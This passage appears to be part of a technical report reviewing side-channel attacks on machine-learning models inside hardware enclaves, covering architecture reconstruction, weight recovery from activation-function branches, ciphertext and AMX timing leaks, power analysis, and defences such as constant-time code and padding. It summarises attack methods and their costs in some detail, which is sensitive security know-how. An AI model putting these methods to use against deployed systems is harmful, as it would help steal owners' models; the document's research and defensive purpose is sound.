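Tests on two established networks outside the 24 combinations give some evidence that the method works beyond those combinations. For LeNet, which has two convolutional and three fully connected layers, the reconstruction identified every layer type but got settings wrong in one convolutional and one pooling layer. For VGG-7, which has four convolutional and three fully connected layers, the only error was in one layer's activation function. Both networks are small and old, and the study did not include a language model.

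### What the attacker needed

The attack assumes that the operator controls the system software, as a cloud provider does, and uses that control to interrupt the enclave after almost every instruction. A semi-honest operator would not obtain these measurements.

The operator must also be able to run the model repeatedly. Park and colleagues averaged fifty recordings for each Darknet model they attacked. If the model is offered through a public service, the operator can send the requests itself, as any customer could.

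Finally, the operator has to know which library and version the owner used, and have the program file that runs in the enclave. With the auditable loader that Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend, the operator would have the code anyway. Keeping the program secret would remove some of the attacker's knowledge, but it would also stop users from checking what the enclave does with their data. An attacker has to do part of the analysis by hand and revisit it when the library changes, though Park and colleagues expect the repeat to take less effort.

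The laboratory conditions also made the attack easier than it would be on a busy server. The team used a desktop computer with an Intel Core i7-10700 processor, reserved a core for the enclave and fixed the clock speed. For simplicity, they assumed that the attacker knew the dimensions of the input image and that the image was square.

Park and colleagues argue that the method could work on other enclaves, because researchers have also single-stepped AMD's SEV and Intel's TDX. They also argue that it could work on other kinds of network, because layer sizes affect loops and branches in those too. Both arguments are plausible, but the experiments covered only SGX and convolutional networks.

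### How much is a known architecture worth?

Some owners would lose almost nothing if the host worked out their model's architecture. Many architectures are public, including those of open models that companies fine-tune for their own purposes, so a host that reconstructs one of these learns only what it could have read in a paper.

*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that most commercial providers of large language models do not publish their models' architectural details. It also shows that an outsider can estimate some of these details without access to the machine running the model. Its method, NightVision, uses the time a service takes to begin its answer and the probability it reports for each token.

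On 32 open models, NightVision's estimates of each model's internal width were off by 23% on average and exact for four models. For models with at least three billion parameters, its estimates of the number of layers and the total number of parameters were off by about 53% on average when the width estimate was good. The method needed more than 200 billion tokens. An enclave's operator starts with more information, because it can already estimate the total number of parameters from the size of the encrypted weight file.

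Even a perfect reconstruction of the architecture would not include the trained weights. To get a working model, the attacker would have to recover the weights separately or train a substitute.

Knowing the architecture can help an attacker train a substitute model or recover the original model's weights. Yan and colleagues point out that attackers who train a substitute from a model's answers must first choose an architecture, and that guessing blindly would take far too much computation. According to Park and colleagues, attacks that recover weights from enclaves typically assume that the attacker already knows the architecture.

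Knowing the architecture can also help an attacker fool the model. Small changes to an image, often too slight for a person to notice, can make a classifier give the wrong answer, and changes designed to fool one network often fool others with a similar structure. Park and colleagues altered 500 images using a network with the architecture they had reconstructed, then tested them on the original network. The altered images fooled LeNet 57.8% of the time, compared with 34.0% for images made using the best of four well-known architectures. For VGG-7, the figures were 83.4% and 46.0%. The team used one public collection of clothing pictures for both training and testing, whereas a real attacker may not have data so similar to the owner's.

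### Defences

The vendors' advice to write constant-time code does little to hide the model's architecture. Programmers can remove branches that depend on secret values, but Park and colleagues recognise functions from long runs of instructions, not from any single branch. Loop lengths are even harder to disguise, because a layer with twice as many outputs requires more arithmetic.

Some researchers have proposed hiding the owner's original design by replacing the network with another that computes the same results but has a different architecture. Park and colleagues object that the attacker can recover the disguised version, which often works just as well. Hong and colleagues changed the library to disrupt their own attack, which then made considerably more errors in the features it recovered.

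Yan and colleagues found that making the matrix multiplication slightly less optimised helped little, and judged that turning off its division into blocks would slow it down too much. They suggest reserving separate parts of the cache for different programs, which Intel processors already support. This would protect against another customer on the same machine, but it would protect an enclave's owner from the host much less, because the host controls the system software that makes the reservations.

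Park and colleagues recommend AEX-Notify, an Intel feature that lets an SGX enclave run a short trusted routine each time it resumes after an interruption. The routine prepares the memory pages the enclave is about to use, which makes it hard to advance the enclave by exactly one instruction. Both the processor and the enclave's software must support the feature. Intel's development kit has included the routine since version 2.22, but Park and colleagues report that most other popular frameworks for building enclaves did not yet support it. AEX-Notify would keep the operator from making the detailed recordings this attack depends on, but a wider layer would still take longer to run and use more memory.

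## Can the host recover weights from input-dependent code?

The host can sometimes recover weights from input-dependent code. Researchers have recovered the first layer of a small neural network from an SGX enclave. Others have shown that a host that can follow the branches of a decision tree, a simpler kind of model, can copy the whole tree. Both attacks depend on code that takes different paths for different numbers, and neither recovered a complete neural network.

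### How weights can change a program's path

Most of a neural network's arithmetic follows the same steps whatever the weights are. But the activation function, the simple function that each unit applies to its total, can leak information about the weights, because the code for some activation functions takes different paths for different inputs. In the earlier example of a single unit, the activation function receives 7. Other weights would give it a different number, which could change the path the code takes.

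Many activation functions use the exponential function, eˣ, which grows so quickly that e⁸⁹ is too large for the usual four-byte format. To save time, programmers have the function check for such cases first and return immediately, which takes far fewer instructions than a full calculation. Spielman and colleagues count eleven ways the exponential function in Intel's SGX library can finish.

A host that can count an enclave's instructions therefore learns roughly how large the total was. If the function exits early because its input is too large, the total must have been above about 89. One observation reveals little about any single weight, since the total combines all the unit's weights. But the host can run the model repeatedly on inputs it chooses, and every run rules out some possible values of the weights.

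### Earlier attacks on floating-point arithmetic

Before anyone counted instructions in activation functions, researchers had found that the running time of a single arithmetic instruction can also leak information about its inputs. *On Subnormal Floating Point and Abnormal Timing* (Andrysco, Kohlbrenner et al., 2015) measured additions and multiplications of floating-point numbers, the format in which computers usually store fractions. On modern x86 processors, the family that Intel and AMD make, the running time could vary by two orders of magnitude depending on the numbers involved. The slow cases involve subnormal numbers, which are so close to zero that the processor needs a special format for them. Andrysco and colleagues used these delays to attack the Firefox browser and a database designed to protect privacy, but they did not attack machine learning systems.

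Two years later, in *On the effectiveness of mitigations against floating-point timing channels*, Kohlbrenner and Shacham identified more families of slow and fast values and noted that the pattern differs between processors.

In 2020, Gongye, Fei and Wahl used the effect to attack neural networks in *Reverse-Engineering Deep Neural Networks Using Floating-Point Timing Side-Channels*. On their Intel Core i7-7700, an ordinary multiplication took 10 clock cycles, but most multiplications involving a subnormal number took 124. In less than an hour, they recovered a network that classifies handwritten digits and has 42,310 weights, based on its published dimensions. The copy classified 96.04% of the test images correctly, the same share as the original.

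Gongye and colleagues showed how an attacker could steal all of a model's weights, but they generously assumed that the attacker could see the model's outputs and time each layer precisely. They did not demonstrate such measurements on a real enclave.

Working with real SGX enclaves, Alder, Van Bulck and colleagues (2020) found in *Faulty Point Unit* that five of seven software packages for building enclaves did not properly reset the processor's floating-point settings when an enclave started. This let an attacker outside the enclave influence its arithmetic and learn from the resulting errors. They recovered 1,000 random secret numbers with an average error of less than one millionth, but from a program that performed a single multiplication, not from a neural network. Intel, Microsoft and other suppliers have since patched their packages.

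Related leaks affect simpler hardware and simpler networks. *Leaky Nets* (2021) describes recovering a network's weights from the timing of multiplications and activation functions on a microcontroller, a small processor for embedded devices. *Subnormal Number Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks* describes an attack on networks whose weights can take only two values. The attack recovered all the weights of an individual unit, but only a fraction of the input layer's weights when scaled up.

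*THOR* (Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that the channel Gongye and colleagues used no longer exists in AMX, a part of recent Intel server processors that multiplies matrices. The paper also reported a different timing leak in AMX that needs no branch in the code, but this leak showed only which of 64 weights in a single-layer network were zero.

### Recovering a first layer from SGX

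Spielman and colleagues single-stepped the enclave while monitoring its pages and counted the instructions in each activation function. This gave them a record without noise, so they did not have to measure small delays.

The main network they attacked estimates insurance costs from 11 inputs. Its first layer has 100 units, each with 11 weights and a bias, for a total of 1,200 parameters. The attack on this network did not target the other 1,021 parameters, which are in two later layers of ten units and one unit. The network ran on TensorFlow Microlite, a version of Google's machine-learning library for very small devices, because the full library relies on operating-system functions that SGX does not readily provide. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew the program's source code and the network's architecture, but not its weights.

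The attack narrows down the possible weights step by step. Spielman and colleagues call the number of steps the search depth, and they compared the recovered values with the real ones at several depths.

| Search depth | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.84 | 786 |
| 15 | 0.27 | 156 |
| 20 | 0.0080 | 4.5 |
| 25 | 0.0005 | 0.26 |
| 30 | 0.0004 | 0.15 |
| 55 | 0.0004 | 0.15 |

The headline result is at depth 20, where Spielman and colleagues describe the average error as less than 1%. But the largest error at that depth is about 560 times the average, or 450% on the same scale. If the errors are absolute differences instead of percentages, the largest is 4.5, which would be just as damaging because all the weights the paper prints for one example unit are below 0.3 in magnitude. So at depth 20, most of the layer was close to the original, but at least one value was badly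 wrong.

Neither figure improved much when the search went past depth 30, and the largest error stayed near 0.15. Spielman and colleagues suspect the cause is a loss of numerical precision in units with very small weights, or with a mix of very small and very large ones. In one test, additional measurements cut the largest error by 28%. The paper's introduction gives an accuracy of more than five decimal places for every weight, but its results section gives three or more, which fits the average in the table better.

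Some models would still work with errors of this size. Spielman and colleagues point out that some networks remain accurate after their owners round the weights to eight-bit integers, so a thief may not need high precision. But they measured only the errors in the weights. They had recovered just one layer of the insurance network, so they could not test how well a stolen copy performs.

For the cost of recovering a first layer, the paper gives a simple formula:

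Q = P × N × S

Q is the number of queries (runs of the model), P is the number of weights per unit including the bias, N is the number of units in the layer, and S is the search depth. For the insurance network at depth 20, Q is 12 × 100 × 20 = 24,000. A preparatory phase adds more queries, which the researchers expect to be a small share of the total in a real network. A log in the paper records 1,439 runs in 953 seconds. At that pace, 24,000 runs would take about 4.4 hours.

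Spielman and colleagues compare their 20 queries per weight with the roughly 100 needed by an earlier attack from Tramèr and colleagues, which used only the probabilities that a model returned with its answers. The comparison somewhat favors the enclave attack, because the earlier attack produced a working substitute for a whole model, whereas 20 queries per weight recover only the first layer. The host also has to single-step the run for each of those queries.

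### How far the result reaches

The attacker must send numbers far larger than an ordinary customer would to push a unit's total into the range where the code takes a different path. Many services rescale their inputs before the first layer or convert them to small integers. Spielman and colleagues acknowledge that either step might defeat the fast version of their attack, leaving a slower one that recovers only some of the weights. A limit on the number of queries would also make the attack harder. They argue, reasonably, that a model's secrecy should not depend on such measures, but an owner whose service already uses them is better protected than the insurance network was.

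The insurance network was also easy to attack because its first layer used the exponential function itself as its activation function. The researchers chose this function to show the problem as clearly as possible. For a more realistic case, they attacked a second network, trained to multiply two numbers, which uses the sigmoid function. Sigmoid is common in neural networks and turns any number into one between 0 and 1. This network's first layer has only 12 weights. The average error was 0.07 at depth 20 and 0.00003 at depth 55, where the largest error was below 0.0004.

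In the second network, the leak came from TensorFlow's own code for sigmoid, which handles very large and very small numbers separately before it calls the exponential function. Replacing only the underlying mathematical library would therefore not have stopped the leak.

Deeper layers are much harder to attack. A host can choose the first layer's inputs, but the second layer receives only the first layer's outputs. If the first layer uses sigmoid, every output lies between 0 and 1, and the totals in the second layer may never become large enough to change the code's path. The code also changes path at totals closer to zero, but the host may be unable to trigger even those changes. Spielman and colleagues collected 35 useful sets of measurements for one unit in the second layer of the multiplication network, which has only five unknown weights. They still could not determine the weights,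 because the measurements did not show whether the totals were positive or negative.

How much of a deeper layer leaks depends on the network. The researchers expect denser networks to be more exposed, because many inputs together can produce larger totals. They left tests of convolutional networks and transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to future work. They ran their experiments only on SGX, but argue that the approach carries over to SEV and TDX.

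Spielman and colleagues consider recovering the first layer enough to undermine SGX's guarantee to protect the entire computation. That is a fair judgement of the guarantee, but an owner who mainly fears that someone will run a copy of the model has lost less, because the first layer alone does not produce the model's answers.

### Why the attacker has to be active

A semi-honest operator could not carry out this attack. In its normal work it can time only whole requests, which include all 111 activation functions of the insurance network and a far larger amount of ordinary arithmetic. A difference of a few instructions in one function would almost certainly be lost in the normal variation between runs.

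The operator has to single-step the enclave instead, which isn't necessary for running a model for customers. It also has to know and choose the inputs. Customers' requests reach the enclave encrypted, so the operator has to send its own. If the service is public, a single request of this kind need not look like tampering. If the owner accepts requests only from a few known customers, the operator would need one of them to cooperate.

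### Which libraries are affected

To see how common the problem is, Spielman and colleagues examined the activation functions in PyTorch and several versions of TensorFlow, two widely used machine-learning libraries. They traced each function down to its underlying mathematical code and looked for memory accesses that depend on the input. The survey covers the exponential function, sigmoid, ReLU (which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero) and softmax (which turns a list of scores into probabilities).

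| Library | ReLU | Exponential | Sigmoid | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow Microlite in SGX, compiled without optimisation | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks |
| TensorFlow Microlite in SGX, compiled with default optimisation | No leak found | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks |
| TensorFlow Microlite on Linux | No leak found | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks |
| TensorFlow Lite on Linux | No leak found | Leaks | No leak found | No leak found |
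| TensorFlow on Linux, for main processors | No leak found | No leak found | No leak found | No leak found |
| PyTorch on Linux | No leak found | Not applicable | Leaks | No leak found if the processor supports vector instructions |

Spielman and colleagues mark TensorFlow's exponential activation function as secure in their table, but this entry is doubtful. They write that the function calls the standard Linux library directly, and they describe that library's exponential as highly dependent on its input. They do not explain the discrepancy.

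The larger libraries leaked less because they are built for speed. They often use vector instructions, which process several numbers at once and would be slowed down by branches. PyTorch's softmax uses them, but falls back on leaky code if the processor does not appear to support them. Inside an SGX enclave, information about processor support usually comes from the untrusted host. PyTorch's sigmoid calls the standard library's exponential function instead of using the vector code, and leaks in every case.

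Whether ReLU reveals the sign of its input can depend on the compiler. In TensorFlow Microlite, the default settings compiled ReLU to machine code without branches. With optimisation switched off, the same source code produced a branch, and execution differed by one instruction between positive and negative inputs, which single-stepping can detect. Spielman and colleagues call the safe result "more by accident than by design". A later version of the compiler could change it without anyone editing the library.

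The survey shows where leaks exist, but not that an attacker could recover weights from each one. The researchers carried out the full attack only on TensorFlow Microlite. They looked for input-dependent paths and memory accesses but did not time individual instructions, so the running time of a function with no reported leak may still vary. Developers can remove the reported leaks by rewriting the functions so that every input takes the same path, as *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers* (2026) proposes for small devices.

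### Decision trees

A decision tree consists almost entirely of branches, unlike a neural network, where branches are incidental and a programmer can often avoid them. A lender's tree might first compare an applicant's income with 30,000. If the income is higher, the program next compares the applicant's debts with 5,000, and if it is lower, the applicant's age with 25. After a few such comparisons, the program reaches a leaf, which contains the answer. Training determines which comparisons the tree makes, in what order and with which thresholds. Most programs carry out each comparison as a branch, so a host that can follow the branches sees the path through the tree.

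Each branch in a tree also reveals something much more specific than an activation function does, because it depends on only one feature of the input and one threshold. The path through an activation function depends on a total that combines all of a unit's weights, of which there are 12 in the insurance network. Depth also protects a tree less than it protects a network. Every comparison in a tree uses the original input, whereas the later layers of a network receive only numbers that earlier layers have transformed. An attacker who can choose the applicant's income and debts can therefore influence a comparison near the bottom of the tree as directly as one at the top, provided that the input still reaches it.

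*TrEEStealer* (Sander, Rabich and colleagues, 2026) tests what this means for decision trees inside enclaves. Such trees are used for tasks such as medical predictions, credit decisions and detecting network intrusions. The paper assumes an attacker who receives only the model's final answer, without any measure of confidence, and who knows the plausible range of each feature but nothing about the tree. As in the attack on the insurance network, the attacker controls the system software and sends its own inputs, so it is not semi-honest.

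The team trained ten trees on public data sets, using a commercial platform's default settings. The smallest had 17 nodes (comparisons and leaves together) and the largest 469. With the branch information, the attack copied every tree, and each copy agreed with the original on all the test inputs. The smallest tree took 55 queries and the largest 20,632. The attack on the insurance network would need more queries than that for a single layer, and the attacker would still not have a working model.

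Sander and colleagues compared these results with the attack by Tramèr and colleagues, which uses only the answers. The older attack copied just one of the ten trees perfectly, and needed 28,088 queries where the new attack needed 4,090. For the other nine, its best copies agreed with the originals on between 3% and 95% of inputs. It did worst on the largest tree, where it made so many queries that it reached the experiment's time limit. A customer could therefore learn much more from the execution pattern and the answers together than from the answers alone.

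These figures measure how well the attack rebuilds a tree when given the correct branch information. In separate experiments, the researchers obtained such information from real enclaves. On an AMD EPYC 7763 server with SEV-SNP, they combined single-stepping with performance counters, which the hypervisor can still read on this pre-Zen 5 processor. On a recent Intel Xeon 6 server with SGX, they used traces that the enclave's branches leave in the branch predictor, the processor component that predicts which path a program will take next.

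The Intel method is limited by how many recent branches the processor records. With the mlpack library, this was enough for trees up to eleven nodes deep. Six of the ten trees in the main test were deeper, with depths from 17 to 32. Sander and colleagues expect that a known extension would lift the limit, but they did not test it.

The researchers found vulnerable code in all three libraries they examined, OpenCV, mlpack and emlearn, though exposure again depended on how the code was compiled. In OpenCV, the SGX attack worked only against debug builds, which developers use for testing, but one of the two release builds was still exposed on SEV-SNP. In mlpack, one compiler removed the revealing branch once optimisation was turned on, while another kept it at every optimisation level. They tested emlearn only without optimisation. A model's owner therefore cannot tell whether a tree is exposed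 just from knowing which library it uses. Code that evaluates every comparison without a branch would stop the attack, and several research systems for SGX already work this way.

Many real services combine the answers of a large number of trees. This usually protects the model well against customers who see only the combined answer, but less well against the host, which can see each tree's branches separately. Sander and colleagues explain that an attacker could recover the comparisons and thresholds of every tree but would have to estimate the answers stored in the leaves. They expect the estimates to be good, but have not yet measured them.

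## Is a model safe once its code takes the same path for every input?

Code that takes the same path for every input stops the attacks on activation functions, but some hardware still leaks information about the numbers being processed. On certain AMD processors, host software can see whether an encrypted value in memory has changed. In partly simulated experiments, researchers used this to build working substitutes for image classifiers. On some Intel processors, multiplication is faster when more of the numbers are zero, and researchers used this to identify which of 64 weights were zero. Neither method recovered a model's original weights.

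### Why fixed code protects the weights

A neural network spends most of its time multiplying matrices, and the steps of a matrix multiplication depend only on the matrices' sizes. If the activation functions also have no branches, two models with the same architecture run the same instructions and access the same addresses, so a host that single-steps them records the same trace for both.

Yuan, Liu and colleagues write in *HyperTheft* that researchers believed weights were secure inside enclaves because the model's code takes the same path for every input. *TENNOR* (2026) calls such programs data-oblivious, meaning that their memory accesses do not depend on any secret, and presents them as one way to reduce leaks that enclaves do not prevent.

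The leaks that Spielman and colleagues found in machine-learning libraries support this argument, since they were in activation functions, not in matrix multiplication. But the argument assumes that a host sees only which instructions run and which addresses they use.

### How encrypted memory reveals a change

The ciphertext side channel exists because the processor encrypts each small block of memory in the same way every time. *CipherGuard* (2025) gives the formula for AMD's version:

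C = E(v xor T(a)) xor T(a)

Here v is the value the program writes, a is the address, E is the encryption function, T turns the address into a mask, and xor combines two strings of bits. At a given address, only v can change from one write to the next, so cryptographers call this kind of encryption deterministic.

A counter that changed with every write would prevent the repetition, but Yuan and colleagues explain that counters take up memory and slow down access. According to Chuang and colleagues, the version of SGX for personal computers avoided deterministic encryption but protected only 512 megabytes. Intel switched to deterministic encryption in its server processors to protect up to a terabyte.

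Suppose a layer has two units, and the program stores their results in the same place, one after the other. The inputs are again 3 and 4, and the activation function replaces negative totals with zero. The two models below differ only in the second unit. In both, the first unit has weights −2 and −1 and a bias of 5, so its total is −5 and the program writes 0.

| | Second unit's weights and bias | Total | First write | Second write | Ciphertext |
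|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2, −1 and 5 | 7 | 0 | 7 | Changes |
| Model B | 1, −3 and 5 | −4 | 0 | 0 | Stays the same |

The two models run the same instructions and write to the same address at the same times. An operator who can read the ciphertext can still tell them apart, as long as nothing else in the block changes. The operator learns only whether the two results were equal, and couldn't tell a second result of 7 from one of 700.

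Researchers first used this channel against cryptographic software. *CipherGuard* gives the example of code that swaps two numbers if a secret bit is 1 and leaves them alone if it is 0. Careful programmers write the code so that it runs the same instructions in both cases, but the ciphertext changes only if the numbers are swapped.

A neural network is a harder target than a cryptographic key. Yuan and colleagues point out that a key's one or two thousand bits directly determine whether the ciphertext changes. A network's weights are in memory before the run begins, so the operator sees only the effects of intermediate results, and only a small portion of those repeat. Two fractions are hardly ever identical by chance, so most of the repetition comes from activation functions, which turn many different totals into the same number, as in the example.

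### What HyperTheft produced

HyperTheft, presented at the CCS security conference in October 2024, generates weights for a substitute model instead of trying to recover the original weights. Yuan and colleagues trained a neural network to produce these weights from a record of which ciphertexts changed. They trained it on their own models, which handled the same kind of input as the victim model but performed different tasks.

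The attacker had to know the kind of input, such as chest X-rays, and whether the victim model sorted its inputs into classes or predicted a number. It did not need to know the victim's architecture or have any data from the victim's task, and it sent the victim no queries. A record of one run was enough for a task with two classes, but a task with ten classes took at least ten runs, one for each class.

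The researchers generated 500 sets of weights for each of 17 kinds of victim, more than 8,000 in total. They reported that the substitutes were 77% to 97% accurate on test data.

| Task | Original's accuracy | Substitute's accuracy | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, two classes | 90–95% | 83–89% | 87–91% |
| Handwritten digits, two classes | 94–98% | 84–97% | 86–98% |
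| CIFAR10 photographs, two classes | 90–95% | 77–88% | 78–87% |
| ImageNet photographs, two classes | 90–95% | 77–87% | 78–88% |
| ImageNet, ten classes, one simple substitute for a ResNet | 90–95% | 68–73% | 70–75% |
| ImageNet, ten classes, 21 simple substitutes voting | 90–95% | 91–94% | 93–95% |

Guessing between two classes is right half the time, so 77% is a modest result. The ten-class results are more impressive, although the accuracy of the single simple substitute falls below the headline range. Voting raised its accuracy to about that of the original without further observation of the victim.

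None of these substitutes contains the victim's weights, and most could not, because their architecture was simpler than the victim's. The best results for handwritten digits came from attacking a vision transformer, a larger network that ran only its attention layers inside the enclave. The rest of the model was public, so the attack had to replace only those layers.

The ciphertext record helped the attacker. An attacker using only the victim's answers needed at least 70% as many queries as the victim had training examples to match HyperTheft. An attacker who started from HyperTheft's weights could reach the victim's accuracy with about 15% as many queries as training examples, compared with at least 80% when starting from scratch.

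Some of that help may have come from the victim's input rather than its weights. The ciphertext record depends on both, and each two-class substitute predicts whether a new image belongs to the same class as the image the victim was processing. CipherSteal, a related attack, uses the same channel to recover inputs.

Much of HyperTheft's evidence also came from simulation. The tool for recording individual memory writes did not yet work with AMD's current firmware, so the researchers simulated it for every model that ran entirely inside the enclave. They report that the simulated and real records were identical for the programs where they could compare them. Only the vision transformer attack used a tool for real AMD machines, which recorded less detail. HyperTheft is therefore good evidence that a network's memory writes carry useful information about what the network does, but weaker evidence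 that an operator could have stolen a complete model from an AMD server in 2024.

Yuan and colleagues call the attack passive because it sends no queries. But the tool they simulated single-steps the virtual machine, so an operator using it would not be semi-honest.

### Does the channel still exist?

Park and colleagues object that HyperTheft is limited to AMD, because software cannot read SGX's ciphertext even with full control of the operating system. Wilke found that TDX blocks such reads too, so the objection is correct for an operator who uses only software.

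Park and colleagues' further claim that a patch can close the channel HyperTheft relies on is more doubtful. AMD released a patch for its third-generation EPYC processors in 2021, after researchers had used the channel to break cryptographic software. That patch protects the area where the processor saves a virtual machine's registers when the machine pauses. HyperTheft uses writes to ordinary memory, and was published three years after the patch. A separate vulnerability entry, Tenable's *CVE-2021-46744*, covers the wider problem of a hypervisor that watches a guest's ciphertext over time.

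AMD's more complete defense is Ciphertext Hiding, a Zen 5 feature that hides a guest's ciphertext from the hypervisor. When it is enabled, host software should be unable to collect the records that HyperTheft needs. Older AMD servers lack this protection.

An attacker with physical access can still get around this protection. Chuang and colleagues attached their recording device to the memory of a Zen 5 server and extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. They told The Hacker News (2025) that OpenSSL's code was fully constant-time and that the processor's Ciphertext Hiding was on.

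The experiment recovered keys, not model weights, and The Hacker News reported in October 2025 that there was no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory. But the weakness will last for some time, because AMD plans no mitigation and Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update cannot change how its existing processors encrypt memory.

### Hardware that works faster on some numbers

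A program can run the same instructions every time and still take longer for some numbers than for others. Dizani and colleagues found this in AMX, Intel's matrix-multiplication unit. On a Xeon Gold 5420+, a program with 1,000 AMX multiplications took an average of 54,005 clock cycles when none of the numbers were zero, 45,953 when half were, and 38,747 when all were. The unit seems to skip some of the work for zeros.

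Their attack, THOR, used these differences against a single-layer network. The attacker had no control over the system software and could only send inputs and time the responses. After 50 minutes, it had correctly determined which of 64 weights were zero, but it learned nothing about the size or sign of the others. In the 16-bit format that AMX supports, 64 weights take up 1,024 bits, and a list of which ones are zero contains at most 64 bits of information.

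THOR is also very slow. At the same pace, sorting a billion weights into zeros and non-zeros would take almost 1,500 years, even if the method worked on deeper layers, which the researchers did not test. The leak is more harmful to owners who have pruned their models, setting unimportant weights to zero to save computation, than to owners whose models contain few zeros.

Dizani and colleagues say running the model in SGX does not remove the timing difference. They could measure it well only when AMX had been idle long enough for its power to drop, so they suggest keeping the unit fully powered, at least while an enclave is running. This raised power consumption by 2.6% to 12.3%.

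### GateBleed and models that vary their work

*GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) describes another leak caused by the same powering-down. An AMX multiplication takes about 50 clock cycles if the unit was just used, but up to 20,000 if it has been idle for long enough. A program that shares a processor core with the model can therefore detect how recently the model used AMX. The researchers could see the difference even when AMX ran inside an SGX enclave.

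GateBleed's delay, unlike THOR's, does not depend on the values being processed. In a later article with the same title, Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues ruled out those values as a cause and traced the delay to the time since AMX was last used. An attacker can learn something from the delay only if the model uses AMX more for some inputs than for others.

A mixture-of-experts model takes different paths for different inputs because it sends each piece of text through only some of its sub-networks, called experts. The researchers built one with two experts of different depths. The attack identified the chosen expert every time when the deeper one had at least eight more layers. With a difference of three layers it was right 69% of the time, and with two layers it did no better than guessing. Experts of equal depth should therefore be hard to tell apart this way.

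The attack also inferred, with 81% accuracy, whether a given sentence had been in the model's training data. Such membership inference could matter in a dispute over private or copyrighted data. The researchers had designed the model to send training sentences mostly to the smaller expert. They describe both this result and the one for the choice of expert as upper bounds.

GateBleed also attacked a six-layer image classifier that could stop after the second layer if it was confident enough. The shorter path was padded with dummy instructions so that every image took the same total time. The attack still detected early stops with 99.72% accuracy, because the dummy instructions did not use AMX. Equal running time therefore does not guarantee an identical path. If a model performed the same matrix multiplications for every input, GateBleed would have no difference to detect.

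Kalyanapu and colleagues state that GateBleed reveals neither weights nor hyperparameters, which are settings such as the size of a layer. The leak is therefore minor for an owner worried about theft, though it may be serious for the people whose data trained the model. Intel confirmed the findings. In June 2024, the server maker Lenovo released a firmware update that removed the deepest power-saving stages but did not stop the attacks on models. Resetting AMX whenever the processor switches between programs would stop them but use 2% to 9% more power at typical switching rates.

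### Power consumption

Power readings can also leak weights. Park and colleagues report that Zhang, Ding and Fei used a processor's own power readings in 2023 to extract weights from SGX, though only from models with ReLU layers. Intel now provides less precise readings, which makes such attacks harder.

Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, tested the limits of such attacks by simulating an attacker who had noise-free measurements and wanted to recover every layer of a trained network. Recovering the exact weights could take more than 150,000 measurements, even for simple networks, whereas fewer than ten were enough to recover an AES encryption key.

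Rounding is part of the reason. In a 16-bit format, the next number after 8 is about 8.008. If a running total is 8, a weight that should add 0.001 and a weight that should add 0.003 both leave it at 8. The processor handles the same number in both cases, so even a perfect power reading cannot show which weight the model has. The data also become less varied in deeper layers, which leaves the attacker with fewer differences to measure there.

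A working copy with approximate weights was much easier to obtain. It took 5,000 measurements for a simple eight-layer network and 20,000 for VGG-11, but 200,000 were not enough for ResNet-18. These figures also assume perfect measurements. With realistic noise, the first layer alone needed more than ten million. Qaiss and colleagues conclude that recovering a model's exact weights under realistic conditions "remains an open challenge". They had in mind devices such as cameras and drones, whose owners can attach measuring equipment. An operator who relies on a server's built-in power readings would have coarser data, and AMD says SEV-SNP has a setting that denies the hypervisor access to those readings.

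### What constant control flow guarantees

If two models have the same architecture and their code takes the same path for every input, the host cannot tell them apart by counting instructions or tracking pages and cache lines, no matter how often it repeats the measurements. This rules out the attack that recovered the insurance network's first layer, but it does not hide the architecture, which determines the path.

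The guarantee also covers only the code. Values may still leak through the way the processor multiplies, saves power or encrypts memory, which a developer cannot see in the program. To protect against power attacks, AMD recommends algorithms that resist power analysis as well as constant-time ones. A model owner therefore has to know which processor will run the model and how the operator has configured it. Host software that cannot read a program's ciphertext on a Zen 5 server may be able to read it on an older AMD machine.

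## Which enclave leaks can be padded away, and at what cost?

Padding means adding dummy work or data so that different secrets produce the same execution pattern. It can remove leaks from activation functions with little overhead, and researchers have hidden the table lookups of a small language model with a 2% to 5% increase in running time. Hiding a model's size or architecture takes far more computation, because the machine has to do the work of a larger model. Padding does not stop a host from single-stepping an enclave, blocking its memory pages or watching its encrypted memory change. Intel and AMD have added hardware protections against some of this, but each leaves gaps.

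### Activation functions

The exponential function in Intel's SGX library can finish in 11 ways. If a host could tell all 11 apart, each call would reveal at most

log₂(11) ≈ 3.46 bits

of information. The real figure is lower, because Spielman and colleagues found that some of the 11 outcomes take the same number of instructions. Small leaks still add up. The first layer of the insurance network makes 100 of these calls in each run, so one run could reveal up to 346 bits. The layer's 1,200 weights take up 38,400 bits, so a host would need at least 112 runs to learn every bit through this channel. (The attack itself needed about 24,000.)

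If a programmer gives all 11 outcomes the same trace, the host can see only one pattern. It therefore learns log₂(1) = 0 bits through this channel, however often it runs the model.

*A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers* shows one way to remove timing differences in activation functions on an ARM Cortex-M4, a small processor for embedded devices. The program computes every candidate result and picks the right one with bit operations instead of a branch. It replaces the exponential function with a ratio of two polynomials, which uses the same additions, multiplications and single division for every input. Simple functions such as ReLU also do dummy arithmetic so that all five tested functions, including GELU and Swish, two smooth alternatives to ReLU, take equally long.

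| Function | Average clock cycles before | Clock cycles after | Largest error measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 9 | 108 | None |
| Sigmoid | 161 | 108 | 0.00005 |
| Tanh | 157 | 108 | 0.00009 |
| GELU | 103 | 108 | 0.0004 |
| Swish | 174 | 108 | 0.0011 |

Three of the functions became faster, because the standard exponential is slow on this chip. ReLU takes 12 times as long, but activation functions are a small part of a network's computation. For example, a fully connected layer with 1,000 inputs does 1,000 multiplications for every activation.

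The errors are also small, although the table understates the one for Swish because it was measured only at whole-number inputs. Just above 8, where the method starts to return the input unchanged, its output is about 0.0027 too high. That is about a third of the gap between neighbouring numbers near 8 in a common 16-bit format, so it would hardly affect most networks.

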